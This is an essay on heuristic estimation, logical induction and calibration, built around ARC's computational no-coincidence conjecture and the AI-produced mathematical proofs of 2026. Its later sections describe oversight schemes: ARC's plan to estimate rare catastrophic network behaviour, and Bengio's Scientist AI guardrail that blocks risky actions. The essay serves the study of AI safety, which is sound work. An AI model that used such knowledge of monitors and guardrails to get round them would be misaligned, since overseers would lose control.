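Christiano and colleagues list six requirements for an estimator. It should give a constant its own value, and its estimate of a sum should equal the sum of its estimates of the terms. It should respect proofs, so that a proof that X is at least 0 rules out a negative estimate of X. Irrelevant arguments should not change its estimates, and neither should repeating or reordering arguments. It should presume independence where no argument suggests a connection.

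These requirements apply to every estimate from the start and to any single expression. But they require an estimator to use arguments consistently, and it could do so and still be far from the truth. A valid argument can even make an estimate worse. If A, B and C are each +1 or −1 and nothing more is known, the estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that A = 1 raises the estimate to 1, which is further from the true sum of −1 if B and C are both −1. Someone who chooses which arguments to present can exploit this.

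In 2022 Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator that met all six requirements. A simple candidate, the midpoint between the best proven lower and upper bounds, gives inconsistent estimates. For two yes-or-no facts about which nobody can prove anything, it assigns 1/2 to each of the four possible combinations of answers. These estimates add up to 2, but they should add up to 1 because exactly one combination must hold.

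*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* adds the principle that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. Consider the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on through √120. With no further information, the estimator assigns each digit an expected value of 4.5 and estimates the sum as 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and once all twenty digits are known, the total is 78. Before seeing the proof about √101, the estimator should expect its next estimate to average 90, because it has no reason to expect a rise or a fall.

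It has proved difficult to turn this principle into a useful requirement. An estimator could comply by recognising questions about its own later estimates and repeating its current one, even if its other estimates were poor. The paper therefore tries requiring multiaccuracy, which means that no simple predictor correlates with the estimator's errors over a distribution of expressions. For one natural problem, finding the exact weights for combining two arguments is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to any puzzle whose solutions are quick to check. For another, the combined estimate of a sum of products of positive numbers is sometimes negative. The paper concludes that this approach is unlikely to succeed.

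### ARC's programme in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 ARC adopted a more concrete goal, which its *Competing with sampling* calls the matching sampling principle. The usual way to estimate a neural network's average output is to run it on random inputs. This works poorly for rare events. If a disaster requires three independent failures, each with a probability of one in a million, its probability is 10^−18, and seeing it once would take about 10^18 runs. Someone who knows what the three failures are, and that they are independent, can estimate each probability separately, with about three million runs in total.

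According to the principle, every network has an explanation, not much longer than the network's description, that helps an estimator predict the network's behavior. Given the time needed to run the network 1/ε² times, an estimator with this explanation should have a mean squared error no larger than that of sampling. The comparison averages over randomly chosen questions about the network, because an explanation could simply contain the answer to a single fixed question.

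The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a term that ARC has not formally defined. Roughly, it must never rely on the assumption that unchecked cases resemble checked ones. ARC illustrates this with the proportion of numbers up to 2^30 that have an even number of prime factors. Suppose someone checks 1,000 of them and 600 have an even number. Sampling gives an estimate of 60%. A mechanistic estimator that starts at 50% and treats the numbers as unrelated adjusts only for the 100 cases beyond the expected 500, which raises its estimate by about one part in ten million. If the true proportion were 60%, ARC would expect a structural reason, which someone could supply as an argument.

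The 50% estimate is good here. ARC wrote that the assumed independence would follow from the Riemann hypothesis. Strictly, the hypothesis implies the slightly weaker claim that the surplus of even over odd cases up to N grows hardly faster than √N, as it would for coin tosses.

The clearest success is an algorithm for networks with random weights, presented in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026). The networks consist of simple layers with n units each. Without running any inputs through the network, the algorithm tracks the means of the units' activations, their correlations and some higher-order statistics from layer to layer. It reaches a mean squared error of order ε² in time of order n/ε², compared with n²/ε² for sampling, provided ε is small enough. In experiments with four hidden layers of 256 units,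 it beat sampling over a wide range of amounts of computation, sometimes by a factor of more than 100.

The theorem holds on average over random weights, for a fixed number of layers, as n grows. It doesn't guarantee anything about a particular network of a given size, though the experiments give good evidence about typical networks of 256 units. AIcrowd and ARC are running a contest to improve these methods, and ARC has announced at least $100,000 in prizes. AIcrowd reports that the methods break down as networks get deeper, and calls the same task for trained networks "remarkably hard".

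ARC also needs a way to find the structure in a trained network and turn it into an explanation that an estimator can use. In its 2026 overview, ARC says that it does not fully understand a single non-trivial example, and that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag". The programme began in 2022 with estimates for individual expressions, but its best results by 2026 are averages over random networks, which provide little information about a single conjecture.

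### The case for each approach

Defenders of logical induction can point out that a single condition, safety from efficient traders, implies convergence, coherence in the limit and calibration, among other properties, and that a known algorithm meets it. Researchers studying heuristic estimators started from a list of desirable properties, and in 2022 they had no principle that implied them all and no algorithm that satisfied them. Benson-Tilsen's point about creative leaps also applies to heuristic arguments, because a trader can use any that a fast program can use to make good predictions.

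Christiano and colleagues accept that a logical inductor would eventually learn to rely on arguments of this kind. They object that, unlike a mathematician, it would not revise its probability for the twin prime conjecture when shown the argument from independence. Such arguments would first have to predict well in other cases. Corfield's objection also applies, since the inductor's prices come without reasons.

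Another criticism is that the theory of logical induction gives no effective estimate of how much computation a reasoner will need for a given task. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) makes this point, and one of its co-authors, Andrew Critch, also co-invented logical induction.

For someone with one conjecture and limited time, the critics have the stronger case. A reader can check the calculation for fourth powers today and look for a connection it missed, whereas a logical inductor comes to trust good arguments only eventually, with no specified time limit. But the calculation for cubes looked just as sound before anyone noticed the formula that links the solutions. Judging how much weight such an estimate deserves would require knowing how often similar estimates have held up under further work.

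Christiano and colleagues compiled a partial record of this kind by sampling from Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory. They judged that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of the conjectures. This shows how often an argument is available, but not how often it leads to the right answer. They add that they cannot measure how easily someone could argue just as convincingly for a false claim, because they have no formal definition of a valid argument.

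## What the guarantees say about one alignment conjecture

The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) plan for explaining neural networks depends partly on the computational no-coincidence conjecture, an unproven claim that its researchers formulated in 2023. *A computational no-coincidence principle*, a 2025 ARC post by Eric Neyman, states the conjecture precisely enough that it can be written as a sentence of ZFC. It is therefore a good case for asking what the calibration theorems imply for someone who hears that an alignment conjecture is 90% likely to be true.

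The idea comes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who asked why mathematicians believe some statements without proof. Nobody has proved that all ten digits are equally common in π, but if 3 made up 11% of the digits, mathematicians would expect someone to find out why. Gowers's principle is that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. ARC's conjecture defines "coincidence" and "reason" in terms of circuits.

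### The conjecture

A reversible circuit turns a string of 3n bits into another string of 3n bits and never gives two inputs the same output. Let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. The conjecture states that there is a polynomial-time program V, which receives a circuit C and a string of "advice", such that:

1. If C has property P, V accepts C with some advice string whose length is polynomial in the size of C.
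2. For 99% of random reversible circuits, V accepts no advice string at all.

Property P is very unlikely to hold by chance. There are 2^(2n) inputs ending in n zeros. If C scrambles its inputs like a random permutation, each of these has a 2^−n chance of giving an output that also ends in n zeros. The expected number of such cases is 2^n, and the chance that there are none, as property P requires, is about e^(−2^n). For n = 20, ARC's suggested random circuit has 400 layers of 20 gates. There are fewer than 10^70,000 ways to build one, and each has a roughly 10^−455,000 chance of having property P, so chance alone should not produce any examples.

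A circuit that flips every bit does have property P, because it turns the final zeros into ones, and its structure makes this obvious. According to the conjecture, every circuit with property P has a feature that distinguishes it from most random circuits, and a short advice string is enough to identify that feature.

Without advice, recognising property P is hard. Given a puzzle with n yes-or-no variables, we can build a circuit that leaves its input unchanged if the first n bits solve the puzzle and flips the last n bits otherwise. This circuit has property P exactly when the puzzle has no solution. Most complexity theorists believe that there is no general way to give a short, quickly checkable proof that a puzzle has no solution (NP ≠ coNP).

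If condition 2 required 100% instead of 99%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which ARC also considers false. The 1% allowance lets V accept some circuits that look suspicious but lack property P. For example, a circuit might leave its first n bits unchanged and scramble the rest. By the same heuristic, such a circuit has P with probability about 1/e, or 37%. V must accept those that have P, and it may accept the others too.

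ARC wants to explain why a trained network performs so much better than a random one, and to use the explanation to estimate how often the network would do something catastrophic. The advice corresponds to the explanation, and V corresponds to a program that can use it. ARC says that if the conjecture is false, it may lose faith that networks are explainable in this sense and change direction.

Even if the conjecture is true, ARC may not have a working method, because the conjecture is only that the advice exists, and finding it could be infeasible. A 90% probability for the conjecture therefore doesn't justify the same probability that an oversight scheme based on it will work. ARC points out in a later overview that most cryptographers believe in a kind of obfuscation that would hide everything about a network except its input-output behavior. ARC therefore hopes to record a network's structure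 as it forms during training.

### What it would take to settle it

For a fixed program V with specific polynomial limits on its running time and advice length, a computer can check both conditions at any given circuit size by trying every circuit, input and advice string. The claim that this V works at every size is therefore a Π1 sentence. The conjecture is that some V works, which makes it a Σ2 ("sigma-two") sentence, one of the form "there is an m such that for every n some checkable fact holds." A circuit that has property P but for which V accepts no advice refutes the claim about that V, but refuting the conjecture requires ruling out every V.

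A reader's comment under *A computational no-coincidence principle* explains why nobody can do this by presenting a family of counterexamples. Suppose someone proves that every circuit in an infinite family has property P. The proof has a fixed length, so V could accept it as advice for each circuit in the family. ARC replies that an indirect refutation is still possible, in which someone shows that every V misses some circuit but doesn't identify the circuit.

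*Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture* notes another obstacle to refuting ARC's conjecture. If the conjecture is false, then NP ≠ coNP, which implies that P ≠ NP. A refutation would therefore solve the best-known open problem in computer science, whether every problem with quickly checkable solutions also has a fast method for finding them. Nobody had published a solution by 25 November 2026, according to Maier (2026), in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*, so nobody had published a refutation either. A proof that P ≠ NP would still leave the conjecture open, because the conjecture allows V some errors.

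ARC thinks the conjecture, if true, is probably independent of ZFC, because it may be impossible to prove in ZFC that no circuit has property P by chance. ARC still considers it realistic to find a particular V that probably works.

Opinions differ on whether the conjecture is true. ARC's post reports in its discussion that many theoretical computer scientists think it is false, and *Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture* tentatively takes the same view. One critic argues that most true statements in mathematics have no explanation shorter than "we checked". ARC answers that the conjecture concerns only coincidences too improbable to expect even once among all circuits. In ARC's experiments, small circuits with property P had a very obvious structure, which is encouraging, but the conjecture is about large circuits.

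The formal sentence could also be true for an uninteresting reason. Another reader noticed that if circuits used only Toffoli gates, a type of reversible gate, every circuit would map the all-zero input to itself, so no circuit would have property P and a V that rejects everything would satisfy both conditions. ARC's suggested circuits avoid this by allowing any of the 40,320 reversible gates on three bits. ARC says there may be other loopholes and that it would revise the statement if someone found one.

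### One forecast in three reference sequences

Suppose a predictor gives the conjecture 90% today. The calibration theorems apply to sequences, so someone has to choose a sequence that includes this forecast. Garrabrant and colleagues discuss the same choice for the sentence "prg(32) = 17", which says that a program outputs 17 on input 32. This sentence belongs to both the sequence "prg(n) = 17" and the sequence "prg(32) = n". The theorems can also relate its probability to sequences that do not contain it, such as "prg(n) > n".

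The simplest choice is to repeat the conjecture every day. If ZFC proves or refutes it, the price tends to 1 or 0, so a logical inductor must eventually abandon 90%. If the conjecture is independent of ZFC, the price settles somewhere between 0 and 1, and no theorem of ZFC shows whether that value was too high. The guarantees do not constrain today's price in either case, and it could be 10% instead without affecting any limit. A predictor that gives 90% on a thousand consecutive days has still forecast only one claim.

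We can also fix a particular V and consider one circuit at a time. Let C_1, C_2, … be an efficiently computable list of circuits, and let the nth sentence be "if C_n has property P, then V accepts some advice for it." All these sentences are decidable. Checking property P takes about a trillion runs of a circuit with n = 20, which is feasible, but about 10^24 runs with n = 40. If V works, all the sentences are theorems, and by provability induction a logical inductor's price for the nth sentence on day n tends to 1.

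Being nearly certain that V works for each circuit does not imply being nearly certain that it works for all of them. If ZFC cannot prove this universal claim, the claim's probability converges to a value below 1, and the criterion does not determine how far below. The conjecture can be true even if this V fails, so the probability of the universal claim does not determine the probability of the conjecture.

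It is also hard to find informative circuits to put on the list. Large random circuits almost never have property P, so the sentences about them are true whatever V does, and even a V that rejects everything would have an essentially perfect record. If researchers instead build circuits to have property P, they already know why the circuits have it, and writing suitable advice is probably easy. A real test of V needs circuits that have property P for no visible reason, and nobody has a fast way to produce large ones.

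The remaining choice is a list of similar conjectures. If a program can generate the list and all its members are decidable, a logical inductor's average error on forecasts near 90% keeps returning to zero. But one member barely changes the average of a long list, so the theorem still holds if a conjecture given 90% turns out to be false. ARC's conjecture may not qualify for such a list, because it may be independent.

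The results of 2026 show how much depends on the list. Mathematicians working with AI, or AI models largely on their own, settled at least six conjectures that year:

- The Riemann hypothesis is true.
- The Unique Games Conjecture, about how well fast programs can approximate solutions to hard problems, is true.
- VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP, is also true. Anthropic and OpenAI published separate proofs on 23 November, as the complexity theorist Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports.
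- The Jacobian conjecture, about when systems of polynomials have polynomial inverses, is false. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* (2026) describes the counterexample that Alpöge announced in July.
- Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, is false. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths* explains the disproof.
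- A hypothesis about the size of the coefficients in certain polynomial identities is false. Researchers had proposed it in a paper for a 2026 conference, and Jin (2026), in *Low-Norm Nullstellensatz Hypothesis for the AND Code is False*, refuted it the same year with a core idea from ChatGPT 5.5 Pro.

Half of these conjectures are true, including two of the three from theoretical computer science. The last one, a recent proposal from a small group, is probably the closest match to ARC's conjecture, and it is false. These are too few cases to base a probability on, and a longer list would still require deciding which conjectures count as similar.

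### How the theory can still help

The case for logical induction is strongest for families of claims that people settle often. Maier describes a public project in which AI agents work on P versus NP and the proof checker Lean tests their claims. After about twenty hours, the project had 457 checked lemmas and five refuted claims. A predictor that assigned each of these a probability of 90% would have been about 9 percentage points too low on average. A trader could profit from such an error within days, so a logical inductor could not keep making it.

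Engineers can use this idea without building a logical inductor. They can record a system's probabilities, run thousands of simple trading programs against the record and see which make money. If a program profits by selling every claim about "all circuits", for example, the system has a bias that they can correct. With the algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues, the limit on each trader's profits also puts a finite bound on such a bias, measured in settled bets.

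But a predictor that is accurate about lemmas may still be wrong about the conjecture those lemmas are supposed to help prove. Maier concludes that the project's numbers do not show that P versus NP is any closer to an answer.

Comparing a predictor with a coherent ideal can be useful even for a single unsettled claim. If NP = coNP, ARC's conjecture is true, provided that fewer than 1% of random circuits have property P. A predictor that accepts this and gives NP = coNP a 5% chance must give the conjecture at least 5%. That is a weak constraint, but *Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture* supplies a stronger one. It shows how to reduce V's errors, meaning the circuits that V accepts although they lack property P:

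1. V's errors are easy to certify. An input and output that both end in n zeros show that the circuit lacks property P, and the advice shows that V accepts it.
2. A fast translation can therefore turn each circuit into a second one, which lacks property P exactly when the original is one of V's errors. (This uses the fact that recognising circuits without the property is NP-complete, so any problem with short certificates translates into it.)
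3. A new verifier accepts a circuit only if V accepts both the circuit and its translation. It still accepts every circuit with property P, because the translation of such a circuit has the property too. It rejects an error whenever V rejects the translation.

The argument requires an extra assumption, called Reduction-Regularity, which implies that each round removes at least a fixed fraction of the remaining errors. If the fraction is 10%, then 22 rounds reduce an error rate of 1% to just under 0.1%. More rounds can reduce it to any level above zero, but the running time rises steeply.

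Suppose a predictor gives 90% to the conjecture and 80% to Reduction-Regularity. To be coherent, it must give at least 70% to the version in which V wrongly accepts only one in a million of the circuits without property P. Anyone who finds 70% too high has a reason to lower one of the other two numbers. Corfield found this kind of reason lacking in a logical inductor's prices, but a person can use it today. This reasoning tests only whether the three probabilities are consistent with each other, and all three may still be wrong.

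### From an ideal market to a real predictor

A guarantee about logical inductors applies to a language model only if the model behaves like a logical inductor. No finite record can show that the model satisfies the logical induction criterion, because a logical inductor can have any prices for finitely many days. Engineers can test whether particular traders make money against the model, but nobody has proved that all efficient traders would fail to do so.

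Some safety proposals would rely heavily on a predictor's probabilities. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose Scientist AI, a system that builds theories to explain data and answers questions with probabilities, but does not pursue goals in the world. It could serve as a guardrail that estimates the chance that another AI's proposed action would cause harm and blocks the action if that chance is too high. Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero in 2025 to develop this approach.

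An earlier paper from Bengio's group, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), studies guarantees for such a guardrail. If the predictor initially gives weight w to the theory that generates its observations and updates by Bayes' theorem, then, with probability at least 1 − δ, that theory's weight stays at or above δw at every step, not just in the limit. This is because the expected value of 1 divided by the weight never rises when the theory is true, so the chance that this quantity ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is at most δ.

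A cautious guardrail can therefore use the highest estimate of harm from any theory that still has a weight of at least δw. If w is one in a million and δ is 5%, the cutoff is 5 × 10^−8, and up to 20 million theories could meet it. An alarming estimate from any one of them would block the action, so the guardrail may block many harmless actions.

This bound assumes exact Bayesian updating, which for a claim in pure mathematics again requires logical omniscience. A real Scientist AI would have to approximate its probabilities, and the bound does not limit the approximation error. The bound applies to uncertainty about which theory describes the world, whereas ARC's conjecture is uncertain only because nobody has worked out whether it is true.

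Measuring calibration directly usually requires questions with known answers. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,500 difficult questions, about two fifths of them in mathematics, and requires models to state their confidence in each answer. The models of early 2025 answered few correctly but usually expressed high confidence, and their calibration errors were typically above 70 percentage points.

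Those figures are out of date, because later models are much stronger. The organisers also screened out questions that leading models of the time could answer, and even a perfectly calibrated model looks overconfident on questions selected because models got them wrong. A fair test on open problems would need probabilities recorded before the answers were known, including those for problems that are still open.

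### The proofs of 2026 as feedback

Such a test could now go much faster than when Garrabrant and colleagues published their theory. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The blogger Zvi (2026) reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that, by one ranking, the manuscripts settled 90 of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics. The average solution took about three hours of computation.

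In a market, this would be like a deductive process suddenly releasing theorems much faster. Traders get their stakes back sooner and can correct more errors. If each family settled one bet, a trader that needs about 6,300 settled bets to rule out a lasting bias of 10 cents could get them from 17 releases of this size.

However, the families are not fully independent. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts after someone found a sign error in one proof. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that many of the November results share a framework based on the geometry of tensors. A predictor that has learned this framework could be right about many of these claims at once without improving on questions outside the framework.

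The published results are also a selected sample. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Suppose a predictor had assigned 90% probability to one claim from each problem, and that each of the 372 families answers one problem. If 335 of those 372 claims were true, the predictor would look perfectly calibrated. But the other 3,628 claims would still be undecided, so the share of all 4,000 claims that are true could be anywhere from 8% to 99%.

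The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* raised a similar concern about the unit distance result in May. It suggested that OpenAI may have tried many of Erdős's open problems until it solved one. If so, the disproof is still correct, but we can infer little from it about a typical problem on the list.

Problems that people or AI systems settle quickly can also differ in kind from those that stay open. The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture consists of three polynomials, so checking it is a routine calculation. No single circuit could refute ARC's conjecture in this way. ARC had first tried a simpler version of its conjecture, about networks of points and lines that contain far too many triangles. That version turned out to be true, but for a reason ARC found uninteresting, which is that such networks allow only limited kinds of structure. This limited structure made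 the simpler version easier to settle, but it is also why the result reveals little about circuits.

Experts' success in predicting the answers to famous problems may not extend to ARC's conjecture. Understanding AI notes that the truth of the Riemann hypothesis did not surprise mathematicians. VP ≠ VNP also turned out to be true, as most complexity theorists expected. This is some reason to trust complexity theorists' judgment, and many of them reportedly think ARC's conjecture is false. But they had studied VP and VNP since 1979, while the ARC researcher who reported their opinion had discussed the new conjecture with only a few professors.

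A good record of predicting whether mathematical claims are true is weak evidence of skill at predicting when they will be proved, and vice versa. Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes a comment by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that, a week before Alpöge's announcement, forecasters still expected a solution to the Riemann hypothesis around 2035. Mathematicians had been right about the answer, but forecasters were wrong by about nine years about when it would come.

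Secrecy can distort the sample further. Axios' *AI's assault on the impossible* (2026) reports that Aaronson was "virtually certain" that AI labs were holding back important results on cryptography. A lab that proved P = NP might keep the proof secret, because a practical method based on it could break most encryption. The proof would also imply NP = coNP and so prove ARC's conjecture. Few experts expect P = NP, but if a lab did prove it, the answer would affect whether the public learned it. Calibration guarantees for delayed answers can fail when the delay depends on the answer.

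### Choosing claims for their high scores

A safety team will probably choose its conjecture deliberately, for example by comparing many schemes and adopting one whose central claim gets a high probability. This is harmless if 90% of all the claims that the predictor gives 90% probability are true and the team chooses among them using only the score. Selection becomes a problem when someone searches for a version of a claim that scores well.

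Suppose half of a set of claims are true, and a predictor assigns each wording of a claim a probability of either 90% or 10%. It assigns 90% to nine out of ten wordings of each true claim and to one out of ten wordings of each false claim. The predictor is perfectly calibrated on single wordings, because 90% of the wordings assigned 90% express true claims, and 10% of those assigned 10% do.

Suppose a team tries ten wordings of each claim, with independent errors, and reports only the highest score. Nearly every true claim will get at least one score of 90%, but so will 65% of the false ones. Only about 61% of the claims reported at 90% will be true. The predictor is as good as before, and the team may not realise it has done anything wrong.

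ARC changed its conjecture for better reasons. The first version was about circuits that output 1 on every input, and V could have satisfied it by testing a few random inputs. The second was about circuits that never output all zeros, but random circuits of that kind did not behave like random functions, so ARC switched to reversible circuits. These changes brought the formal statement closer to Gowers's idea. But anyone who asked a predictor about each version and kept the one with the highest score would make the same mistake as the team with ten wordings.

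Reporting every score solves the problem in the example. If nine of the ten wordings score 90%, the claim is almost certainly true. If only one does, the odds are about 43 million to one that the claim is false, but the team that reports only its best score would still report 90%.
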